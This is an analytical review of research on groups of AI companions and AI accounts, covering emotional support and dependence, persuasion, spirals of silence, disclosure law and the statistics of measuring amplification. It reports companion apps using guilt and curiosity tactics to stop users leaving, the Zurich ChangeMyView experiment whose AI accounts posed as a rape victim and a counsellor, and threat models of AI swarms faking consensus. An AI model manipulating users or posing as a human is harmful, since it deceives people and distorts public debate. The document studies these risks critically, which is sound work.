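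Researchers have compared emotional support from one agent with support from several, but only in single sessions. The best evidence on emotional dependence comes from longer studies of people who talked with one agent.

### More ties or weaker ones

People can become strongly attached to a single AI companion. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users treat companions as attachment figures, wanting to stay close to them, turning to them for comfort and missing them when they are gone. In one survey De Freitas cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member.

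Someone with three companions has three such ties, and the companions also appear to have ties with each other. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Dyads to Groups*, expect this network to make a person feel more connected than a single tie would. They also argue that a group is harder to dismiss than an individual. A user who complains about her sister may suspect that one companion is just being nice when it takes her side, but three companions that confirm each other are more convincing. Their agreement could comfort her, but it could also turn her against her sister, a risk similar to the polarization that Song and colleagues looked for when agents agreed with a participant.

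A group of AI companions can also give someone a sense of belonging. It can have running jokes and a shared history, and a user who stays away for a week may feel that she has missed something.

Leaving may also be harder with several companions, because they could all ask the user to stay. De Freitas points out that a companion that seems upset at a goodbye appeals to the user's wish to look after others. The user then has to abandon someone who appears to need her, as well as give up a source of comfort.

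A group of AI companions might be easier to leave than a single one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about how his companion would go on if he could no longer talk to it. He might have worried less if it had had others to talk to. A user with several companions also has less time for each, and may tire of them if they all sound alike.

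Companions in the same app usually depend on the same company and often on the same model, so one update can change all of them at once. Having several companions would offer little protection against such a change, though it should make losing just one of them hurt less. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and more often described the total loss of a companion's personality.

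### Support from one agent or two

Hu and colleagues ran three experiments with agents running on GPT-4o. In the first, they analysed the answers of 140 people, who talked with one agent or two. They asked each person to discuss two problems: one that made them angry, such as a conflict with a friend, and one that made them afraid, such as trouble with money or health. Each conversation lasted at least five rounds. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much the conversation had made them feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings.

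Perceived support averaged 5.39 with two agents and 4.83 with one. The 0.56-point difference is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. People also rated their connection to the agents 0.585 points higher when there were two, but did not rate them reliably more trustworthy.

Hu and colleagues estimate that the stronger connection accounts for 0.35 of the 0.56 points. But participants rated support and connection in the same questionnaire, so feeling supported may instead have made them feel closer to the agents.

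The experiment also lacks a proper single-agent control, because the two agents could together write up to 600 characters per round, while the single agent could write only 300. People with two agents could therefore get twice as much sympathy and advice, which might explain the whole difference.

A single request to GPT-4o produced both agents' messages, so that they could build on each other without repeating themselves. The two agents were therefore less separate than they looked.

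The statistics make the result look more certain than it is. Most participants had two conversations, and the analysis treats the resulting 262 ratings as if they came from 262 people. Hu and colleagues report that a difference this large would occur by chance 0.6 percent of the time. If each person's two ratings were correlated at 0.5, that figure would be between 2 and 3 percent.

### Larger groups and different kinds of support

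The second experiment, with 137 people, compared groups of two, three and four agents. The third, with 215 people, gave pairs of agents different roles. An emotional agent offered sympathy and encouragement, and a practical one offered advice and information. The table also includes a pilot study with 74 people, in which the agents replied in the style of an online forum.

| Experiment | Agents | Perceived support (1 to 7) |
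|---|---|---|
| First | One | 4.83 |
| First | Two | 5.39 |
| Second | Two | 4.91 |
| Second | Three | 5.33 |
| Second | Four | 4.92 |
| Third | Two without assigned roles | 4.82 |
| Third | First emotional, second practical | 5.01 |
| Third | First practical, second emotional | 4.90 |
| Third | Two emotional | 4.59 |
| Third | Two practical | 4.30 |
| Pilot | One, in a forum | 5.44 |
| Pilot | Four, in a forum | 4.99 |

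Group size made no reliable difference in the second experiment. Hu and colleagues conclude that people gain from a second agent but little from a third or fourth, possibly because interchangeable agents give them more to read without adding anything new. This is plausible, but each condition had only about 45 people, so a real effect of group size could have gone undetected. Three agents scored 0.42 points higher than two, a difference almost as large as that between two agents and one in the first experiment.

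Mixing emotional and practical support produced the highest averages in the third experiment. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence for their prediction that the mix matters. However, if the mix had no effect, differences this large would occur by chance 8.7 percent of the time, which is above the usual limit of 5 percent. The analysis also counts most people twice.

The results for connectedness are clearer. People with two emotional agents felt 0.76 points less connected to them than people whose agents had no assigned roles, and people with two practical agents felt 1.22 points less connected. The researchers had told both kinds of agent not to offer the other kind of support. People may want both sympathy and advice, which a single agent can provide.

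The pairs without assigned roles had the same basic instructions in all three experiments, but they scored 5.39 in the first and only 4.91 and 4.82 in the other two, close to the single agent's 4.83 in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because each experiment had different participants, but it suggests that the advantage of two agents in the first experiment may have been partly due to chance. Neither later experiment included a single agent, so neither could confirm that advantage.

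In the pilot, the single agent did better than the group of four, although the difference could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the forum layout, which gave each agent its own thread and may have made people feel that they were having four conversations at once. Message length could also have contributed, because one agent may be as supportive as two if it can write longer messages. In a printed example from the single-agent version, the agent's first reply has about 650 characters, more than twice the limit in the first experiment.

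The benefit may also depend on who receives the support. In the first experiment, the estimated gain through connectedness was 0.94 points among people with household incomes below $35,000 and 0.27 points among everyone else. Hu and colleagues suggest that people with less reliable support in their lives respond more strongly to signs of connection. If so, the people who get the most comfort from a group of agents may also have the fewest other places to find it.

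People can feel well supported by AI agents without becoming dependent on them. Participants in Hu and colleagues' study met the agents in a single sitting, which could take as little as 14 minutes including the questionnaires. That was too short for anyone to come to need the agents or withdraw from friends, and the researchers did not ask about either.

### A social network with only one human

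Social.AI is an app that looks like an ordinary social network, except that the user is the only human. The user chooses types of followers, such as supporters, pessimists or "haters", and many AI agents reply to each post within moments. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) studied public comments about the app and how new users experienced it.

The first analysis covered 883 comments about a social network app with AI users, taken from social media, app reviews and news sites. Concerns about risks came up 238 times, while the feeling of being supported came up 36 times. Many people feared that bots would drown out human voices online or thought that company without people was not really social. One commenter predicted that advertisers would pay to have the AI users mention their products. Others welcomed the app, including one who wrote, "Love this imaginary social network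 because the real ones have always let me down."

Yu and colleagues then asked 20 people who had never used Social.AI to use it every day for a week and keep a diary. At first, the replies made many of them feel noticed. One participant got replies from so many AIs that they wrote, "I feel like a celebrity." Another felt less alone, and a third, who had complained about exam stress, found the answers encouraging.

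Participants' enthusiasm often faded. Their diaries contained 80 mentions of sameness, compared with 24 of feeling supported and 17 of feeling popular. One participant picked different types of followers, hoping for more varied replies, but got much the same ones. Another enjoyed the flattery on the first day, but later lost the desire to communicate because the agents only agreed with him and gave him nothing to respond to.

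The diaries also contained 41 mentions of shallow emotional connection. By the fifth day, one man felt "lonelier than without using" the app. A doctoral applicant who wanted sympathy after a setback received grand theories instead.

Some participants found the number of replies exhausting. They could not read them all, and answering one could bring several more. Agents also kept asking about earlier posts, and one woman felt pressure to think of something worth posting so that they would stop talking about her old posts. Another participant felt guilty that agents were generating so many replies for his amusement. These participants felt obliged even though they knew that no person was waiting for an answer.

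These experiences support both sets of expectations about groups. With several companions, participants immediately felt attended to, but later found the company repetitive and demanding. The study did not compare the group with a single companion, which might also have become tiresome within a week. The participants, mostly young and recruited through an American university, had not sought out the app, and only six were highly familiar with AI companions. A lonely person who chooses such an app might respond very differently.

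Hu and colleagues' paired agents also built on each other's messages, whereas one Social.AI participant complained that its agents all answered him but didn't really interact with each other. This complaint and the forum pilot suggest that people feel less connected to agents that reply separately than to a group that talks together. An experiment could test this by giving people the same agents and the same amount of text in either one shared chat or separate threads.

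### Heavy use and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on dependence, in which each participant used one agent. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

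A questionnaire measured emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. Separate questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. After the first week, dependence averaged 1.45, so most people felt little need for the chatbot.

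People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were more dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier dependence. They were also lonelier, saw less of other people and showed more problematic use of ChatGPT. Daily use was most strongly linked to dependence.

Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so the random assignment does not show that heavy use caused dependence. Someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons might have turned to the chatbot more often. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one at all makes people more dependent or lonely.

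Fang and colleagues found that, with the same amount of daily use, people assigned to personal topics were less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The link between long use and dependence was also stronger for people assigned to non-personal topics. Emotional conversation was therefore not a reliable sign of dependence, and an agent that helps someone make every decision may create more dependence than one that listens to their troubles. The study did not establish why this pattern appeared.

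People who trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend also tended to be more dependent on it. In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, adding a second agent made people feel more connected but did not reliably increase their trust, so it is hard to predict from these studies whether a group would create more dependence than one agent. The risk could rise if the group persuades people to stay longer, or fall if it tires them, as Social.AI did.

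The participants were also light users compared with many people who have AI companions. They averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

### Guilt at the farewell

Companion apps sometimes try to keep people talking after they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the companion's reply. They did this 200 times with each app.

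Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent in Chai to 59 percent in PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31 percent and Character.ai at 26.5 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation. It produced no such replies, so companies can build companions that let people leave without manipulating them.

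The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the companion would suffer if the user left. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something interesting the user would miss, or described the companion physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The companion's next message was either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies.

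| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the person | Further time in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that the person had not answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the person's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
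| A hint that the companion had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer, but guilt did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and people who felt angry often wrote back to object. In a review of 250 conversations where people had replied to a manipulative message, three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

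An extra minute in a chat is not dependence either, and the tactics could drive people away. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, but participants had used the companion for only 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that the tactics will work better on people who are already attached, because they have more to lose when a companion appears distressed.

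Both the audit and the experiment involved one companion at a time. Several companions could each hold back a piece of news, so a person who had heard one companion's news would still have a reason to stay for the next. A polite person might also feel obliged to say goodbye to each of them. Replying to four companions would look like greater engagement than replying to one, even if she wanted to leave just as much. But pleas from several companions would be easier to recognise as a tactic and might provoke more anger.

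### A year with several chatbots

No published study appears to have followed people who talked with the same group of companions for months and measured whether they became dependent on it. The week-long Social.AI diary study comes closest, but it did not measure dependence.

Longer studies usually give every participant the same single agent. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 people who already had AI companions talked with a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see it much as they saw their own companions. A week with Social.AI may therefore have been too short to show how attached its users would become, although the diaries suggest some would have quit before growing attached.

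In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app with many different AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Every participant had talked with at least three chatbots before joining the study. On average, participants felt comfortable discussing private matters with about two.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and share more personal information with them a year later. Those who were heavily engaged after a year had lower well-being, even after accounting for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which explained much of the link with well-being. The link between intensive use and time with people was modest (standardized coefficient −0.17, where 0 means no link).

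Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have turned to chatbots and avoided company, rather than becoming unhappy because of the chatbots. More than 60 percent of the original participants did not return for the follow-up, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. About a quarter of those who did return had stopped using chatbots.

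The study cannot show whether several chatbots create more dependence than one. The number of chatbots a person confides in is one of seven items in the intensity score, with others such as daily time and feeling out of touch without the chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues analysed the score as a whole. Talking with three characters in separate chats also differs from joining a group whose members know each other. To isolate the effect of a group, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one companion or several.

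### Rules for companion chatbots

California enacted SB 243, one of the first laws specifically about companion chatbots, in October 2025. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reports that most of its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, and that annual reporting begins in July 2027. New York had already enacted a law with similar transparency and safety provisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, but California was the first to add protections specifically for young people.

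The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. According to an analysis of the bill, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell that user they are talking with AI. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. People injured because an operator breaks the rules can sue.

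The law's definition of a companion chatbot does not distinguish between a system that presents one friend and a system that presents ten who always agree. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly describes a companion chatbot as "an artificial intelligence system" that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. Each companion in a group chat seems to fit this description, and the whole group might too, since one system can play several characters.

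Suppose a user mentions suicide in a group chat with three AI companions. One gives a hotline number, but the other two continue the earlier conversation, which could make the referral easier to ignore. An operator that tests each companion separately would not notice this problem.

Disclosing that companions are AI may also do little to reduce the pressures a group creates. Participants in a diary study of Social.AI knew that every other account was artificial, but some still felt popular, guilty or obliged to reply.

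## Groups of AI accounts that pass as people

Unlike users of Social.AI, people who read the comments under a news article usually assume that other people wrote them. If one operator controls all the commenting accounts, these readers see a synthetic consensus, in which one operator or model creates the appearance of agreement among many.

### What changes when agents seem human

Agreement among strangers looks like independent evidence. If an undecided reader sees five commenters endorse a claim, and believes that each judged it independently and is right 70 percent of the time, the odds that the claim is true rise to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If one model wrote all five comments, the odds should be only 7 to 3. People fall for the illusion of consensus even when they can see that several reports share a source, and fake accounts hide the source.

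Disagreeing with people also seems to carry a social risk. A coworker can remember an awkward remark or repeat it to others, and a chatbot normally can't. In Venerina's experiment, people's spoken and written answers differed far more often with human accomplices than with an artificial voice. People should therefore comply more with agents that pass as human.

AI accounts that pass as people may not change more minds than accounts that are openly AI. In Tomaino's study, participants who thought their partner was a person argued back more and changed their minds less. An operator who disguises AI agents as people would make them seem independent and add social pressure, but could lose some of the advantage that AI has when people see no point in arguing with it.

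Agents also seem to have more influence when they blend in. In Chen and colleagues' description game, players were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they judged to be artificial, and more willing when the description resembled their own or was typical of the group. An agent that copies a community's way of talking could benefit from all three. It may also be hard to spot. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) argues that how someone converses no longer reveals whether they are human.

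### Politics among simulated coworkers

Small group chats are a likely setting for such pressure. A user of a large platform can ignore a political post without anyone noticing, but silence in a chat among colleagues can draw attention, as Dolan (2026) points out in *People shift their political opinions to match the room in small group chats*. Dolan's article covers two experiments by Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University, published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*.

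According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), the researchers asked 360 Americans to imagine that they had just joined a company and that three coworkers had invited them to an informal chat. One coworker raised a topic, gave an opinion and asked the newcomer for theirs. The five topics were gun ownership, immigration, abortion, compulsory vaccination of children and teaching about gender in primary schools. Each conversation lasted five rounds, and participants wrote whatever they liked.

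The coworkers were AI agents instructed to defend either liberal or conservative positions throughout. GPT-5.2 then scored the participant's stated position in each conversation from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). In the second experiment, participants also rated their own ideology on a five-point scale before the chat.

| Analysis | Conservative chat | Liberal chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
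| Without allowing for participants' own ideology | +0.21 | −0.56 | 0.77 |
| Allowing for participants' own ideology | +0.12 | −0.38 | 0.50 |

The larger difference is almost a fifth of the scale. In the second experiment, the political leaning of the chat explained 4 percent of the variation in what people wrote, and their own ideology explained 22 percent. People mostly wrote in line with their own politics, with a modest shift towards their coworkers' views.

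However, the participants knew from the start that the coworkers were AI, so the experiment does not show what happens when agents pass as people. The effect could be larger among real colleagues, whose opinion of the newcomer matters. It could be smaller if participants playing a new employee acted out the caution they thought a new employee would show.

The experiment also measured only what people wrote in the chat. Dolan says the findings suggest that people's statements do not always match their private beliefs. That is a reasonable guess, but someone whom the coworkers had convinced would have written the same messages. The researchers would have had to question people privately after the chat to learn who was convinced and who was only going along.

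The size of the effect is uncertain for two more reasons. The figures compare conservative chats with liberal ones, so they do not measure how far either group moved people from what they would have said alone. And GPT-5.2 scored messages in the context of a conversation. If the coworkers' messages affected how it interpreted an ambiguous reply, it would have scored the two kinds of chat differently even where participants had written much the same thing.

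### How a few bots could silence people

Fake accounts can change a public debate without changing anyone's mind. According to the spiral of silence theory, which the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed in the 1970s, people who think they are in the minority tend to keep quiet. Their view then looks even rarer, so more of the people who share it keep quiet too.

*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer simulation of this process. Each simulated person holds one of two opinions and never changes it. Their confidence rises when most of the neighbours who speak up agree with them and falls when most disagree. A person whose confidence drops below a personal threshold stops speaking. Bots count as ordinary neighbours, but they keep speaking however many of their neighbours disagree.

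One extra voice can matter. Suppose ten people in a neighbourhood are discussing a new road, with five for it and five against. A bot joins the opponents, so there are now six voices against the road and five for it. The most timid supporter falls silent, leaving four supporters against six opponents, which gives the next most timid even more reason to stop. The process ends if the remaining supporters are bold enough to keep speaking, but otherwise it can continue until only opponents are speaking, even though half of the people still want the road.

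Ross and colleagues found that in a highly polarised debate, bots making up 2 to 4 percent of the network could tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases. The result depended on the bots' positions in the network and how densely its members were connected. Even without bots, the best-connected participant determined the final consensus 60 to 70 percent of the time, so one well-placed bot can have as much influence as many others.

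The low percentage also depends on starting with a polarised population split into two evenly matched camps. A small push can then decide which camp goes quiet, but it would do little against a large majority. The simulated people learn about public opinion only from their neighbours in the network. Real people also learn about it from their families, newspapers and opinion polls, and they may suspect that an account that repeats itself is a bot.

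Simulations differ on where bots do the most damage. *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019) models users who have limited attention and prefer to share good content. Bots did more damage when they targeted random users than when they targeted the best-connected ones, and penetrating a critical fraction of the network mattered more than writing attention-grabbing messages. This model simulates what people pass on, while the earlier one simulates who dares to speak. Both predict a tipping point, but its position depends on the model, so the figure of 2 to 4 percent is not a measurement of any real platform.

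Survey evidence supports the idea that feeling outnumbered keeps people silent. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) collected 627 responses from 108 members of political communities on Reddit. Of those who thought they were in the minority on a topic, 72.6 percent stayed silent. They were half as likely to post their view as people who thought they were in the majority, which implies that nearly half of the latter group stayed silent too. The effect was weaker in communities that members considered inclusive. However, a survey cannot show that feeling outnumbered caused the silence, because quiet people may see less support for their views for other reasons.

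The theory also means that counting how many people changed their minds can miss the harm. A campaign may widen the gap between the opinions people perceive around them and the opinions people hold, without changing anyone's private opinion. Cabrera and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Ross's, start from the possibility of such a gap in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (2021).

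### How many people campaigns reach

A fake account on a real platform may have no readers, whereas a simulated bot always has neighbours who read it. In the best-known case, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US presidential election. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked the accounts that survey respondents followed to the agency's posts and found that 1 percent of users received 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans made up most of that audience, and the posts were least likely to move them further. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

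This study observed people instead of assigning them to see the posts, so it cannot rule out a small effect or an effect on a few individuals. The posts were also broadcast to a general audience, and an account that answers someone's question and remembers the reply might influence people more.

Although the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used a modern language model, its AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention, according to OpenAI. The articles by its invented journalists were distributed more widely, as about a dozen outlets published or republished them. In the Russian operation described at the same time, some false claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

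These cases suggest that getting a message in front of people remains harder than writing it. The invented journalists reached the audiences of existing outlets, which commenting accounts could not do. But reach is a poor guide to how a group of agents might affect one person. In a private chat of four, three AI accounts reach only one person, but they make up 75 percent of the network, far above any threshold in the simulations.

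### The experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView without telling its members or moderators. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

The comments came in three versions. Some responded only to the post. Others also used the poster's personal details, such as age, gender and political leaning, which a second model had guessed from their Reddit history. The rest came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. The accounts sometimes claimed an identity to support their argument. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

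In a draft, the researchers reported that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The rates were 17 percent for generic comments, 18 percent for personalised ones and 9 percent for those from the specially trained model, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. Personalisation made almost no difference, as in Hackenburg's experiments.

The comparison with people is much less secure. The human rate covered everyone who commented, including people who wrote a single sentence or arrived late to a long discussion, while every AI comment was a deliberate attempt to persuade. The invented identities may also have made the AI comments more persuasive. A poster who is persuaded by a supposed rape victim's account of the justice system is responding to the person they think wrote it as well as to the argument. Posters also award deltas publicly, often within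 hours, and may do so out of politeness or because of a passing impression.

The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. Members had not consented, and the forum's rules required commenters to disclose AI-generated text. The moderators also objected that the researchers had used invented traumas and personal profiles to manipulate people. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would take formal legal steps.

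The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harmful content and that telling people in advance would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as fully as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

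Researchers can also study political discussion on Reddit with participants who know they are being observed. According to the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, one team created six private Reddit communities of up to 100 Americans each, who discussed 20 political topics over four weeks. This design would have to change to study agents that pass as people, because participants who know which accounts are artificial are no longer fooled. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues told players that some partners might be AI, but not which ones. This warning makes people more suspicious than usual, but it lets them refuse to take part.

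Each comment by the Zurich accounts was a separate attempt to persuade a poster, and the researchers did not have several accounts support each other in the same discussion. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about amplification. It does show that AI accounts can take part in a forum devoted to careful argument for months before its members learn about them.

### The argument about AI swarms

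In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about AI accounts that work together, unlike those on ChangeMyView. *Science* published the paper in January 2026, and its 22 authors include the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision.

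They argue that earlier campaigns needed either many employees, who are expensive, or simple bots, which give themselves away by repeating themselves. Language-model agents can each write differently and hold a conversation, so an operator can now run many believable accounts without a large staff. The agents can also join a community, learn how its members talk and try out several messages to see which works best.

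The main danger, on this view, is synthetic consensus. People rely on what others around them seem to think, and a swarm can pose as those others. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass people until they withdraw from public debate, and to fill the web with text that later AI models will learn from. This text could make the deception outlast the campaign, because a future assistant might repeat the invented consensus as common opinion.

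They propose that platforms continuously monitor for coordinated behaviour, that developers test how persuasive their models are, and that an international observatory collect evidence of AI influence. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a largely different team, applies the same concern to democracy and development in Africa.

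The *Science* paper is an argument about what existing abilities make possible. It reports no experiment in which a swarm changed anyone's opinion, and it describes the ultimate impact of swarms as "not predetermined". Each step in the argument has some support: models can hold persuasive conversations, agents can coordinate, and people overvalue agreement that comes from one source. This support does not establish whether the steps together would produce large effects outside the laboratory.

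Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the main objection in 2023, before anyone had written about swarms in this form. They argued that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False claims have never been scarce, most people pay attention to a few familiar sources, and making falsehoods easier to produce or better written does not give people more time to read them. The weak results of the Iranian comments fit this argument well.

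Field evidence from broadcast campaigns gives only limited reassurance about agents that join conversations people are already having. A member of a parenting forum who asks about vaccines wants answers and will probably read the first five, so the swarm does not need to attract an audience. The forum's members and moderators do need to accept its accounts, which can take a long time, but a program can easily wait. Nobody has published comparable evidence on swarms in small communities.

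### Whether labels reduce influence

Telling people that an AI wrote what they are reading is an obvious remedy, but it may not make the text less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

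An AI label can even make an argument more persuasive. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes Stanford research which suggests that people may be more receptive to an opposing view if they think it comes from an AI, because arguments they would tune out from a person can seem more credible. Tomaino's findings also suggest this. But Chen's players were less willing to copy partners they believed to be AI. A label may weaken influence that depends on fitting in, such as copying a stranger's description of a shape, more than influence that depends on reasons, such as a policy message.

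If so, labels would matter more for groups of accounts than for single messages. A reader can still judge an essay after learning that it comes from an AI, but she has no reason to care what five friendly neighbours think of her once she learns that they are programs. This prediction is untested and may not hold, since Song's participants felt more pressure from several openly artificial agents than from one.

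Labeling an account as AI does not necessarily make it useless for honest purposes. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot that added missing perspectives to a discussion widened the range of arguments even when users knew it was an AI.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, imposes two relevant duties. Companies that provide AI systems meant to talk with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The second duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

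The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, and state laws differ in what triggers the duty:

- California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.
- Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot in trade if a reasonable consumer might think it was human.
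- Utah requires many businesses to disclose an AI when a customer clearly asks, and has stricter rules for some sensitive conversations in regulated professions.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, imposes a separate duty on apps that offer relationships. A campaign that spreads political hostility without trying to sell anything or sway a vote could fall outside all of these state laws. California's bot law also covers only accounts whose posts are all or almost all automated, so an operator who has an employee approve each message could argue that the account is not a bot.

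Covert operators, such as a foreign intelligence service running fake journalist accounts, will ignore rules that require AI accounts to be labelled. Labels on law-abiding accounts may also make the unlabelled ones look more human. Against these operators, disclosure rules mainly help by giving platforms and prosecutors clear grounds to act once they have found the accounts.

### One operator behind several accounts

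None of these laws generally requires an operator to reveal that several accounts belong together. For example, five accounts in a local forum might support a new shopping centre, each labelled "AI". A reader might think that five residents have each set up an assistant to speak for them, or that models from five companies have separately reached the same conclusion. If the shopping centre's developer runs all five accounts, the reader is badly misinformed about how much independent support the project has, even though the labels are accurate.

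A label that identifies an account as AI omits a more important fact if the account is one of several with the same operator. Five accounts with one operator and one instruction provide no more evidence than a single account does. The label could include this fact by naming the operator and the number of accounts, for example "one of five accounts run by Northgate Developments".

A label would have to be hard to overlook, since Yousif's readers made almost no use of such information. Platforms could go further and combine the five comments into one, so that readers would see one speaker with five arguments.

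Such a rule would harm some people who have good reasons to keep two accounts apart, such as a teacher who posts about her work under her own name and about her illness under another. If the rule applied only when accounts with the same operator take the same side in one discussion, it would not affect her. It would also cover a company that pays ten employees to post under fifty names, whether or not an AI writes any of the posts.

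## How to measure whether several agents add influence

Whether a platform should merge five accounts run by the same operator depends partly on how much influence the other four add. To find out, researchers have to measure amplification, which is the influence of several agents minus the influence of one agent presenting the same content. Most experiments on groups of agents either had no single-agent control or were too small to estimate amplification well.

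### An estimate and its uncertainty

Song and colleagues' results for disagreeing agents show how uncertain such an estimate is. The amplification with three agents was 0.67 points, but 0.16 points of that came from people in the single-agent group moving, on average, away from the agent's position. Those 0.16 points would have remained even if the three agents had changed nobody's opinion. A study should therefore report the change in each group as well as the difference between them.

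The uncertainty depends on the size of each group and on how much its members differed. The standard deviation was 1.02 points among the 33 people with three agents and 0.80 among the 31 with one. The standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value, is

√(1.02²/33 + 0.80²/31) ≈ 0.23 points

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.2 to 1.1 points. On a scale from 1 to 6, an effect of 0.2 points would hardly matter, but an effect of 1.1 points would be more than a fifth of the scale.

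### How many participants a study needs

Researchers can calculate in advance how many people they need. They choose the smallest effect they care about and express it as d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 percent threshold, they need about this many people in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

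The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The table converts d into points on Song's scale, using a standard deviation of 0.92.

| Effect (d) | Points on Song's scale | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 392 |

With about 31 people per group, Song and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.7 or larger, and their estimate was 0.73. If the true effect were d = 0.3, or 0.28 points, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in five. Each of those detections would exaggerate the effect, because a difference would have to be at least 0.46 points to count as significant. Small studies that report a group effect therefore tend to overstate it.

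Testing whether amplification is larger when agents pass as human would take even more people. Researchers would have to compare one agent with several, both among people who know the agents are AI and among people who do not. To detect a difference in amplification of d = 0.3, they would need about 350 people in each of the four groups.

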